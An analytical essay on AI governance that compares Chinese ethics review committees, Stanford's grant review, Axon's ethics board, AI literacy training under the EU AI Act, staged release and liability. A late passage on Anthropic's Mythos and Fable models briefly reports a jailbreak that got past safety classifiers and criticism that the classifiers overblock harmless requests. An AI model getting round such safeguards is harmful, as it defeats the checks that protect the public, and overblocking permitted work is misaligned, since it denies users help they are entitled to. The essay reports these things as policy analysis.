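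American medicine has had a bad experience with commercial review boards. In 2009 congressional investigators revealed that they had sent three of these boards a plan to test a nonexistent surgical gel. Two refused it and one approved it. A sponsor who can choose among boards needs only one that will approve a bad plan. China's centres answer to the authorities and may be less eager for customers, but cities that want to attract AI companies also have a reason to be lenient.

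### What has changed since 2023

The 2026 Measures added less than their publicity suggests. *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, the 2023 rules as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, already listed AI models that can manipulate public opinion and highly autonomous systems that could endanger life. The 2023 rules also provided for expert re-examination and emergency reviews. The 2026 Measures add the service centres, require AI expertise on the committee, and contain a much fuller set of questions for members about data and algorithms.

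The questions are still hard to answer once they are written down. Zhu (2026) reports in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* that Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics in China's industrial and information technology sector, wants to turn abstract principles into measurable indicators. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a similar point in late November, when researchers founded a national society for science and technology ethics. According to the science ministry's newspaper, she said that ethical positions have principles but lack concrete standards of measurement, which makes them hard to apply.

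Those who want measurable criteria are right about some of them. A committee could ask for error rates by language, or for proof that the system keeps its records for a year. But if it could reduce every criterion to a number, a committee would be unnecessary. A project's value is the hardest of the six criteria to measure, and a committee that had to rate it would probably give most projects about the same score.

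On 30 November China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines for research on intelligent robots. Under the guidelines, developers of robots for children, old people or disabled people should carry out a special risk assessment and guard against emotional manipulation. Developers of companion robots should assess how hard it will be for a user to stop using the robot, and must not optimise it to increase attachment or time spent with it. This last rule is concrete even though it sets no numerical limit, because a committee can check what a development team is optimising for and refuse the project if it is hours of use.

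### The pilot programme

The industry ministry launched a trial of the new system on 9 May 2026. It chose provinces that already had national pilot zones for AI, and cited algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the growing risks, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Each province was to nominate one or two cities. Under the terms described in SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, the cities had from 1 June to 30 November to help organisations set up committees and review centres, assess real projects and report risks to one another. The provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert re-examinations. The whole programme was meant to produce more than five standards and a database of cases.

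On 26 August the industry ministry said that it was organising reviews and services in several cities. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, like CAICT, announced plans for carrying out the Measures. In July researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai launched the second version of Mirror, a system of AI agents for ethics review (Fudan University, *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026*, 2026). Such a tool might help a small committee spot gaps in an application, but it would be a poor substitute for the members, who are there because some questions need human judgement.

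The pilot ended on 30 November, and each city has to submit a closing report. The cities that perform best will get publicity, favourable policies and money. This could distort the results, because cities meet their targets by holding reviews and writing standards, not by stopping bad projects. Three re-examinations are very few for a province, though enough to find out whether 30 days is realistic. The most useful information in the reports would be how many projects the committees refused, how many they changed, and what they changed.

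### Stanford's condition for research money

In 2020 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI made its grants conditional on an Ethics and Society Review, which required researchers to consider how their project might affect society. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and other Stanford researchers designed the review and published an evaluation of its first year in 2021.

Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal that describes a risk, gives a principle for reducing it, and explains how the project will follow that principle. For example, a team developing software that detects depression from the way people use their phones might name the risk that employers will screen staff with it, and promise to license it only to clinics. The grant programme first selects the projects it wants to fund, based on their scientific merits. A panel of professors from fields such as computer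 science, philosophy, medicine and sociology then reads the statements and either accepts them or asks for more. The researchers get no money until they complete the process.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for further work on all six of the large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every one. The most common problems included harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data, and the chance that somebody would misuse the research. A medical review board would have had to ignore many of these problems.

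All 26 researchers who answered a survey said they would go through the review again, and 15 (58 per cent) said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the true share could be from 37 to 77 per cent. The researchers were also judging a scheme run by colleagues at an institute that funds them, which may have made their answers more favourable. The evaluation did not follow the projects to see whether the changes prevented any harm.

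Even so, the result is encouraging. The panel sent back 16 of 41 proposals, which shows that it was reading them, and the review influenced the design of about half the projects while requiring only a page of writing and a few hours of professors' time. But the panel did not refuse any proposals in its first year, so it is unclear what would happen if it had to stop a project that the university badly wanted.

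### Axon's ethics board

Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members were outside experts, including academics, civil liberties advocates and people with police experience, and it could only advise. The board seemed to work well at first. In 2019 it recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, because the technology was unreliable and worked less well for some groups than for others, and Axon agreed.

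The company also consulted the board about a small trial of drones carrying Tasers, which police would use only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. This plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected, and the board had not had a proper chance to consider it. Smith paused the project within days, after heavy criticism, and nine board members resigned.

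The board's members understood the technology, had enough time to think and had the courage to say no, but they had no power to make the company listen. Their resignations arguably did some good because they alerted the public that something was wrong. But a board that depends on resigning can do so only once, which leaves it no way to deal with the company's next project.

A Chinese committee has more formal power than Axon's board, because it can refuse a project or end one that is under way. Companies are now setting up their own committees, including the social network Soul App, which founded one in June 2026, as reported in 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). The value of Soul App's committee will depend on whether it ever refuses a feature that would keep lonely users online longer.

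### Members, money and expertise

Critics doubt that a committee will refuse much when the employer chooses its members and pays for its office. The Measures require organisations to ensure that the committee can work independently, but do not specify how. An outside member helps, but the others can easily outvote one outsider, and a company can replace members when their terms end. The second review, by government experts, is a better protection because the company does not choose them, but it covers only three kinds of project and has a wide exemption.

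Stanford's design deals with this better because the panel belongs to the organisation that funds the research, which loses little if one project fails, since there are always other applicants. Governments, foundations and perhaps investors could copy this design, but companies that fund their own research could not, and those companies build the most capable AI.

A related worry is that committees will approve everything. A high approval rate is weak evidence of this. Stanford's panel supported all 41 projects but improved many of them, and researchers who expect a review may drop their worst ideas before applying. Better evidence would be how often a committee asks for changes and whether anyone checks that the team made them. China's committees must do follow-up reviews, which should help, but they don't have to publish their findings.

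Many committees also know too little about AI. 张 (2026) reports in *AI与伦理* that Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, says the competence of Chinese review committees is uneven. He wants every committee to include specialists in the relevant field or at least hire independent advisers. The Measures call for AI experts, but few are available, and the people who best understand a new model often work for the company building it. Service centres could share the available experts among many organisations. Even an expert mostly has to rely on a file written by the head of the project, because the Measures do not require the committee to try the system itself. Having the committee do so once a prototype exists would be an easy improvement.

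### Political criteria

CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes the draft of the 2026 Measures as requiring committees to confirm that a technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The final text does not use that wording, and none of its six criteria mentions the Party. Most of the criteria would be familiar to regulators in Brussels or Ottawa. But the Measures cover projects that affect "public order", among other interests, and experts chosen by the government may review any system that can shape "social consciousness".

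Vague criteria make political interference harder to detect, because a committee can refuse a project on political grounds and cite a poor balance of risks and benefits. By contrast, when a regulator tests a chatbot with a list of forbidden topics, outsiders can see the list. Committee members may not even need instructions to refuse a project, because they know what would embarrass their employer.

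Defenders of committees can answer that all ethics review depends on contested values, and that medical boards do useful work in countries with very different governments. This is a fair reply for the triage chatbot, since a Chinese committee and a Canadian one would probably have similar concerns about it. It is less convincing for a program that helps citizens organise petitions. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make it harder to pass off a political refusal as an ethical one, though it would not remove the political pressure.

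## The view that developers and operators must be trained

People who put training first argue that a person who does not know what a system gets wrong can neither assess nor supervise it, however good the procedure is. An ethics committee can catch a bad project only if its members understand what they are reviewing. Everyone else who applies a rule about AI needs the same understanding, including those who choose the test cases, answer the questionnaire, think of the defeaters and monitor the running system.

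A well-known case from American health care supports this view. Many hospitals used software to identify patients who needed extra care, but its developer had trained it to predict each patient's costs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in the journal Science that this disadvantaged Black patients, because the health system had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The software predicted costs well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. An engineer trained to ask whether cost is a fair measure of need might have noticed it before writing any code.

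"Training" can mean practice in ethical reasoning for developers, knowledge of a particular system for operators, or a general understanding of AI for reviewers. A course that suits one of these groups may be useless for the others, and laws that require "training" or "literacy" often don't specify which kind.

### Ethical reasoning for developers

The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, at Santa Clara University in California, published free training materials for technology companies in 2018. They include case studies and seven workplace tools. In one tool, the "pre-mortem", a team imagines that its product has failed badly and works out how the failure happened. With other tools, the team considers whose interests it has overlooked and who might want to abuse the product. Google said that year that more than 100 of its employees had tried a course based on these materials.

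The engineers building the triage chatbot could hold a pre-mortem in an hour. They would imagine that a man has died of a heart attack in the waiting room after the chatbot put him in the least urgent category, and then suggest how it happened. Perhaps he typed "indigestion", or his daughter typed for him and left out the pain in his arm. Each explanation gives the team a new test case, so the exercise is worth doing even with engineers who have no interest in philosophy.

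Harvard University trains developers while they are still students. Since 2017, philosophers in its Embedded EthiCS programme have taught short sessions within ordinary computer science courses. Students learning to build a classifier might spend a class on what it means for one to discriminate, and then do an assignment on it. Teaching the ethical question alongside the technique that raises it seems better than a separate ethics course, which students can forget after the exam. But one session per course is not much, and a graduate who spots a problem at work still needs a manager who will listen.

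### Knowledge of one system for operators

Operators can often learn what they need much faster. In the trial of the retina program IDx-DR, the people taking the photographs had no experience of eye imaging. They took a four-hour course on how to take the pictures, what to do when the program rejected one for poor quality, and how to submit them for analysis. The course did not cover ethics, and the operators did not need it to.

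The FDA treats such a course as part of the product. Under its rules for this type of device, the developer must supply a training programme and test how it affects users' performance. This rule is better than most laws on AI training because the developer must check that the course prepares people for the job.

A triage nurse needs a harder course, since she has to disagree with the chatbot when it is wrong. She would have to learn which complaints the chatbot underrates, how to change a triage level, what to do when the chatbot is down, and where to report a mistake. She could then practise on 40 past cases, including eight that the chatbot underrated. The hospital's safety case relies on nurses noticing three in four of the chatbot's errors, so the hospital might set the pass mark at six of those eight.

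That would be a fairly weak test. A nurse who notices only half of the errors would still pass about one time in seven. She would also be looking for mistakes, because people on a course expect trick questions. At four in the morning on the ward, she may be less alert to them after seeing the chatbot get the last fifty patients right. The hospital could use more cases, but no course could replace the continued measurements on the ward that its safety case already requires.

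In its guidance on AI literacy, the European Commission warned that relying on a system's instructions for use, or asking staff to read them, might in many cases be "ineffective and insufficient".

### Competence for reviewers

In *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) describe a course they designed for members of medical ethics committees and ran in France and South Africa. They offer it as a one-hour lecture or a three-hour module. The module starts with an hour on how AI works and the ethical problems it raises in health care. Trainees then spend an hour reviewing invented projects in groups and another comparing their findings.

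They receive a checklist and a glossary in advance. The checklist has eight parts, covering the role of AI in the project, explainability, data, bias, security, human oversight, patients' welfare and autonomy, and wider social and environmental effects. The glossary defines twelve terms, such as "fine-tuning" and "synthetic data".

The invented projects are an app that coaches people with recurring depression, an AI model for designing antiviral drugs, and a breast cancer system that hospitals train together without sharing patients' scans. The drug project is the best exercise because a reviewer who checks only for consent and privacy could easily approve it, even though it might help somebody make a biological weapon. The team writes enthusiastically about preventing pandemics, and near the end of the description it promises to put its model and data, including simulated virus variants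 that do not yet exist, online for researchers everywhere.

Trainees first use the checklist to find the main issues, then pick out the serious ones and write recommendations. Aucouturier and Grinbaum emphasize this second step because they know a checklist can turn ethics into box-ticking and leave people feeling that a project is safe once every box is ticked.

Three hours is short, and the glossary has at least one gap. It defines alignment as the use of filters and control systems to prevent undesirable behaviour, which leaves out how training shapes the model. A reviewer who knew only this definition might check that a system has a filter without asking how the model behaves when someone gets round it.

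The course will also age quickly. Its designers expect the materials to last at least five years, which seems optimistic. They report that many committee members still ranked hallucinations (plausible but false answers) as the most serious concern, although these had been a bigger problem in 2021 and 2022 than in newer models.

### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has made training a duty for every organisation that develops AI systems or uses them in its work, whether or not the systems are high-risk. The duty covers, for example, a two-person advertising agency that drafts slogans with a chatbot.

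The duty concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition also covers people affected by AI, but organisations only have to consider their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf.

EU lawmakers weakened the AI literacy duty in July 2026, in the same regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July, they must take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee a specific level for any individual. Both versions require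 them to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and on whom.

The old duty was not absolute either, since "to their best extent" excused an organisation that tried hard and failed. But an inspector could ask whether the training was "sufficient", and a hospital could hardly have claimed that a general video about AI was sufficient for triage nurses. The hospital can now argue that the video supports the development of their literacy, although its duty to consider the setting still weakens that argument.

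The change could have gone much further. The European Parliament and Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a working table from the negotiations, sets out what each institution wanted:

| Version | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original Article 4 | Developers and deployers | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level, to their best extent |
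| Commission, November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage developers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level |
| Council, March 2026 | Commission and member states | As the Commission proposed, with EU-wide objectives |
| Parliament, March 2026 | Developers and deployers | Take measures to support improvement, with no guarantee for any individual |
| In force since 27 July 2026 | Developers and deployers | Take measures to support development, with no guarantee for any individual |

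The Commission would have removed the duty from organisations altogether. Austria, Poland and Bulgaria wanted to transfer at least part of it to the Commission and member states, while Malta, Belgium, Spain and France wanted it to stay mainly with developers and deployers, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. The Council, which represents the national governments, eventually sided with the Commission.

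The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), objected, recommending that any new public duty to promote literacy complement the responsibility of the organisations that develop and use AI, not replace it. Parliament took a similar view, and the final text follows its wording almost word for word, according to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission and member states must now support organisations' efforts, and the Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

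In recital 8 of the regulation, the European Union gives two reasons for the change. One is that strict obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every kind of developer and deployer. The other is that data, for which the recital gives no figures, indicated an additional compliance burden, especially for smaller companies. The Commission's draft had also called the old duty ineffective, but the negotiators dropped that claim.

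The argument about burden has some merit. The advertising agency can teach its staff in an hour, at almost no cost, that chatbots invent facts, and its owner might then spend much more on a lawyer to find out whether an hour is "sufficient". But the practical examples the Commission must now publish could have solved this problem on their own, without lowering the standard for hospitals and banks.

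Nobody will learn how well the old wording would have worked, because national authorities were not due to start enforcing Article 4 until August 2026, a few days after the new wording took effect.

The Commission's guidance from May 2025 still gives a reasonable idea of what a course should contain. According to the National Law Review, staff should learn what AI is, how it works, which AI their organisation uses, and what its opportunities and dangers are. The organisation should then consider whether it develops AI or only uses it, and what people need to know about the risks of each system. Only this second part would help the triage nurse, because the first could be the same in every company in Europe.

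Companies will probably give more attention to their records. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the law requires no specific outcome, which for compliance teams means documenting training and awareness programmes. An attendance list is easy to produce and an inspector may accept it, so a company has little reason under Article 4 to find out whether the attendees learned anything.

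### People who oversee high-risk systems

The AI Act is stricter about people who oversee high-risk systems. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. For the triage nurse, competence means recognising a heart attack, and training means knowing which heart attacks the chatbot tends to miss. Authority means she can change the triage level without asking anyone. Support includes enough colleagues on shift to give her time to look at each patient.

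Article 14 in turn requires the developer to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent and trained people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

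These duties are much closer than Article 4 to what supporters of training want, because they tie the training to a specific system and job. Canada's directive and the American memorandum on federal AI do something similar for government staff. The penalties are also clearer, since a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, while the Act lists no specific fine for Article 4 and leaves penalties to member states.

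The duty to train overseers was never in doubt during the negotiations. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the Council's presidency proposed a recital clarifying that people working with high-risk systems would still need AI competence. But the postponement of the high-risk rules also delays Articles 14 and 26, so until December 2027 at the earliest, the AI Act's only training duty for a recruiter using high-risk hiring software is the weak one in Article 4.

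### Chinese training provisions

China's 2022 position paper called for "institutionalized" training. This might mean the kind of training described in an Opinion that the central government issued in March of that year, which called for ethics teaching in relevant degree courses and ethics training when scientific staff start a job or take on a research project. Such training would be hard to avoid, because it would be tied to steps in every scientist's career.

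The 2026 Measures on AI ethics review are vaguer. In Geopolitechs' translation, Article 7 covers public education about AI ethics, with a role for scientific societies and the media. Article 8 offers support for universities, research institutes, hospitals, companies and scientific societies that run training, and for developing degree programmes and curricula. Neither article requires companies to train anyone or sets a number of training hours or a syllabus.

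The Measures contain two firmer provisions. They apply the 2023 rules on the duties of ethics committees, which include training the committee's own members in ethics review and the organisation's scientists in ethics. A committee reviewing an AI project must also consider whether the qualifications of the project's technical staff "meet relevant requirements". The Measures do not specify these requirements, so a committee could ask for proof of ethics training or accept an engineering degree.

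Article 11 allows the new service centres to offer training as well as reviews. This makes sense for start-ups that could not organise their own courses. But it adds to the conflict of interest at centres that both advise and review, because reviewers may find it awkward to fail people their centre has trained.

Digital Watch's *China launches AI ethics review pilot programme* reports that the ministry running the 2026 pilot also called for training materials, ethics education courses and early-warning systems to support the pilot cities. The cases the cities collected during the pilot could be good teaching material, particularly any that a committee refused. A new committee member would learn more from ten real files with the reasons for each decision than from another list of principles.

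### Company courses and certificates

The Commission has a repository of AI literacy initiatives from organisations in Europe. data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI* says that it contains more than 40 initiatives from companies and the public sector, which the EU's AI Office gathered through two surveys. The repository is useful for a manager who has to design a course and does not know where to start. But the organisations describe their own work, and those with nothing to show had no reason to reply. The Commission has also warned that copying a practice from the repository does not guarantee compliance with Article 4.

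Large companies can reach nearly all their employees by making a course compulsory. Microsoft, which has more than 200,000 employees, added a module on responsible AI to its annual business conduct course and reported that 99 per cent of employees had completed the course by the end of 2023. The completion rate does not measure what employees could do afterwards. A module for the whole workforce also has to suit accountants and salespeople, so it cannot go far into the choices that engineers face.

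Smaller organisations can use free courses. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) recommends two of its own for Article 4, an introduction to AI and "EU AI Act Essentials". AI Campus, a German provider with public funding, welcomed the decision to keep the duty in a milder form. *Elements of AI*, which the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched in 2018, checks learning more than most courses do. To pass, students must complete at least 90 per cent of the exercises and get at least half of them right. This is a low bar, but students cannot pass just by playing videos.

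Professional bodies set stricter exams. The International Association of Privacy Professionals introduced a certificate in AI governance in 2024, with an exam of 100 multiple-choice questions on how AI works, the laws that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use. A hospital might want someone with this certificate to read the chatbot's test report, but the exam doesn't test whether that person would challenge a chief executive who has already announced the launch date.

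These courses are all general. They give people the vocabulary to ask sensible questions, but a company that sells a triage chatbot or a hiring tool will have to write the course on that product itself, because nobody else knows enough about its faults. Hospitals could require such a course when they buy an AI product, as they already do with much other equipment.

### How many people get any training

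Organisations do not have to report what they do to comply with Article 4, so it is hard to know how many comply. In the best large survey of training, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, just before the duty began. Only 39 per cent had received any AI training, at work or elsewhere. The survey covered the general public, including people who never use AI at work, so the figure for operators may have been higher. But the 39 per cent could include people whose only training was one webinar.

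The gap matters more as more people use AI. The think tank interface wrote in 2026 that nearly a quarter of European workers were already using AI for their work. It also found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires, and argued that general digital skills frameworks are not enough for workers.

The softer wording makes compliance figures even less informative. A company whose only measure was a short video may have fallen short of the old standard but may meet the new one, so the compliance rate could have risen in July 2026 even if no one had learned anything new. It would be more useful to survey operators on whether they can name a mistake their system often makes and say what they are supposed to do when it happens.

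### Who gets the blame

Apart from doubts about whether training works, the main objection to this view is that it can shift responsibility from the people who design a system to the people who have to use it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

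In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed, had been looking at her phone. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one some months before the crash. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the company, although federal investigators criticised how it assessed risks and supervised drivers.

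The driver was clearly at fault, and she knew what her job was. But Uber had assigned her alone to monitor a car that rarely required her to intervene, and people do that kind of task badly. Another training course would have cost less than putting a second person back in the car, but it would probably have been less effective.

A hospital could make the same mistake. If a nurse has signed a form saying she understands the chatbot's limits, managers may be tempted to blame her for the next missed heart attack, even if she had sixty patients and no time to read the chatbot's reasons. Article 26 partly guards against this by requiring that staff have authority and support as well as training. To enforce it properly, an inspector would have to check the staff rota as well as the training records.

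## The view that products should be released in stages and corrected in use

Training courses and tests on old cases cannot show how nurses will use a triage chatbot at four in the morning. For this reason, some people think most of the effort should not go into a long examination before release. They would give the product to a few users, watch closely, fix what goes wrong and then let more people have it. Most of them still want some testing before release, but they think a month of small-scale use teaches more than another month in the laboratory, and that courts can deal with careless companies.

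OpenAI argued early for releasing products in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news articles, and held back the full version for fear of spam and fake news. It released the smallest of four versions first and the largest in November, looked for misuse in between, and found no strong evidence of it. This is only weak support for staged release, since GPT-2 may have been fairly harmless from the start.

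GPT-3, the next model, provided better support for this view. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), Miles Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that they had prepared for the risks they expected from it, such as misleading political content. They also had to stop spammers promoting dubious medical products and users acting out racist fantasies. A longer examination before release would probably have meant more tests for propaganda.

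Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that gradual releases give the public and governments time to adjust. He also wrote that the balance between the benefits and risks of release could shift as models became more powerful, and that the company would then change its plans.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, applied a similar argument to technology in general in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He wanted experiments with new products to be legal unless somebody could make a compelling case that a product would do serious harm. A system like the FDA's requires the developer to prove its case, whereas Thierer puts the burden of proof on whoever objects. He feared that lawmakers who plan for the worst outcomes would prevent the best ones. These losses are hard to see because nobody can name the patients whom an unreleased product would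 have saved.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can judge a model's safety apart from its use, take a related position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to reduce the damage when it does. An email filter that catches phishing, for example, works whichever model wrote the message. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because society would then depend on those companies never failing.

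Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in September 2026 that testing AI was not enough and that countries had to build their defences, as Stan (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*.

### How the hospital could do it

Suppose the emergency department sees 1,000 patients a week, 50 of whom need a doctor immediately. For the first four weeks, the chatbot rates every patient, but the nurses cannot see its ratings. The hospital can then check how it rated 200 emergencies. If the chatbot underrates 4 in 100, about eight of those ratings should be too low. In the second stage, the day nurses see the ratings while a doctor rechecks every patient. Night nurses see the ratings next, and then nurses at other hospitals do.

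Before each stage, the hospital should write down which result would make it stop and who can give the order, because people who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to carry on.

Small stages protect patients, but they are slow to reveal rare faults. If a fault harms one patient in 5,000, this department would need about 15 weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. A hundred departments of the same size would see the fault within the first week, but it would harm about twenty patients in that time.

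Correcting a product in use also depends on somebody noticing the harm it causes. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. The AI laws that set deadlines for reporting incidents don't help with incidents that nobody recognises. A patient whom the chatbot wrongly sends to the back of the queue may go home and die, and the hospital may never connect the death to the chatbot's error.

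### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models in 2026 is an example of a staged release. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in a popular video program, and automated tools had run that line five million times without detecting the flaw.

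Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals had a comparable tool. The company committed up to $100 million in credits for this use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

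The April announcement also set conditions for releasing a model this capable to the public. Anthropic would develop safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs and try them first on a less risky model. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version.

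Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported in its system card that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. The public got most of the new model's abilities but few of its new hacking skills, which Anthropic reserved for vetted organisations. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, based on their work.

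These safeguards inconvenience honest users, and a biology student would trigger them far more often than a novelist. Anthropic expected the classifiers to trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and imposed a 30-day data retention period, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the classifiers overeager because Anthropic had tuned them to avoid missing dangerous requests, even if that meant blocking harmless ones.

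The restricted stage clearly did some good, because it let developers fix old flaws in important software, which examining the model alone could not have done. It is less clear how much the stage taught Anthropic about releasing such a model safely. The chosen organisations had no wish to misuse the model, so watching them would reveal little about how criminals might attack the safeguards. The public report was also not due until 6 July, four weeks after the general release, so outsiders had no guarantee of reading its lessons beforehand.

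Early in the public stage, the Amazon jailbreak led the company to train a better classifier. This is roughly what supporters of correction in use have in mind, although the US government had forced the company to withdraw the model in the meantime.

The argument is weaker for biology. A company can learn from a hacked website, but an epidemic would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to make novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

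### Liability in place of prior checks

Many supporters of early release rely on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, to make developers careful. Suppose another month of testing would cost the triage chatbot's developer $5 million and prevent three of the ten deaths its faults would otherwise cause in the first year. Courts would award $3 million for each death. If the developer expects to pay for every death, the extra testing saves it $9 million in damages, so it will do the testing without an official requiring it.

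In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when liability for harm works better than regulation in advance. Liability has an advantage when the company knows more than the regulator about the risks and the cost of reducing them, which is usually true in AI. It is also cheaper to run, because courts act only when somebody is hurt. But it fails when injured people are unlikely to sue successfully, or when the company cannot pay for all the harm it might do, and both are serious problems in AI.

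If only one family in four sues and wins, the extra month of testing saves the developer $2.25 million instead of $9 million, and it no longer pays for itself. The real share may be lower, because a family would have to find out that a chatbot had rated their father, and then show that he died because of the rating and not because the ward was full or his heart attack was too severe to treat. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many frontier laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and tests for anyone to establish who should be liable.

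The developer may also have arranged for somebody else to pay for any harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a British parliamentary report, found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. If a contract makes a hospital pay for harm caused by a model, the developer has little financial reason to fix it.

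The EU has tried to make these cases easier to win. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new directive on defective products, which covers software, including AI. The injured person does not have to prove that the developer was negligent. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if its technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, so it would help the heart patient's family but not an applicant whom hiring software had unfairly rejected.

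Rules of evidence cannot make a company pay for damage that exceeds its worth. If a company worth $1 billion has a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage, removing that risk is worth up to $100 million to society. But the company can lose only the $1 billion it has, so removing the risk is worth just $1 million to its owners, and they will spend no more than that on it.

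The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, proposed in 2024 that developers of some advanced AI should be strictly liable for harm, as companies that use explosives are. Developers would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care, so victims would not need to prove negligence. But a bankrupt company cannot pay, whether or not its liability is strict. Compulsory insurance would do more to ensure that victims are paid. However, an insurer asked to cover $100 billion of damage would want to examine the model before anyone used it, which would bring back pre-release assessment, run by a private company.

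### What waiting costs

Estimates of the cost of checking AI systems before release vary widely. In 2021 the European Commission calculated that its proposed AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for the conformity assessment, a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of most technology regulation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a firm with a turnover of €10 million might pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system.

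Much of that second figure is the cost of setting up a quality management system, which the Commission's advisers had estimated at €193,000 to €330,000. Some of those advisers, at the Brussels think tank CEPS, replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that only a firm starting from nothing would pay that much, and that most AI systems would not be high-risk. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of applications to be high-risk. CEPS seems to have the stronger argument, but it was defending its own work. Nobody can yet compare either estimate with actual costs, because the EU has postponed the requirements.

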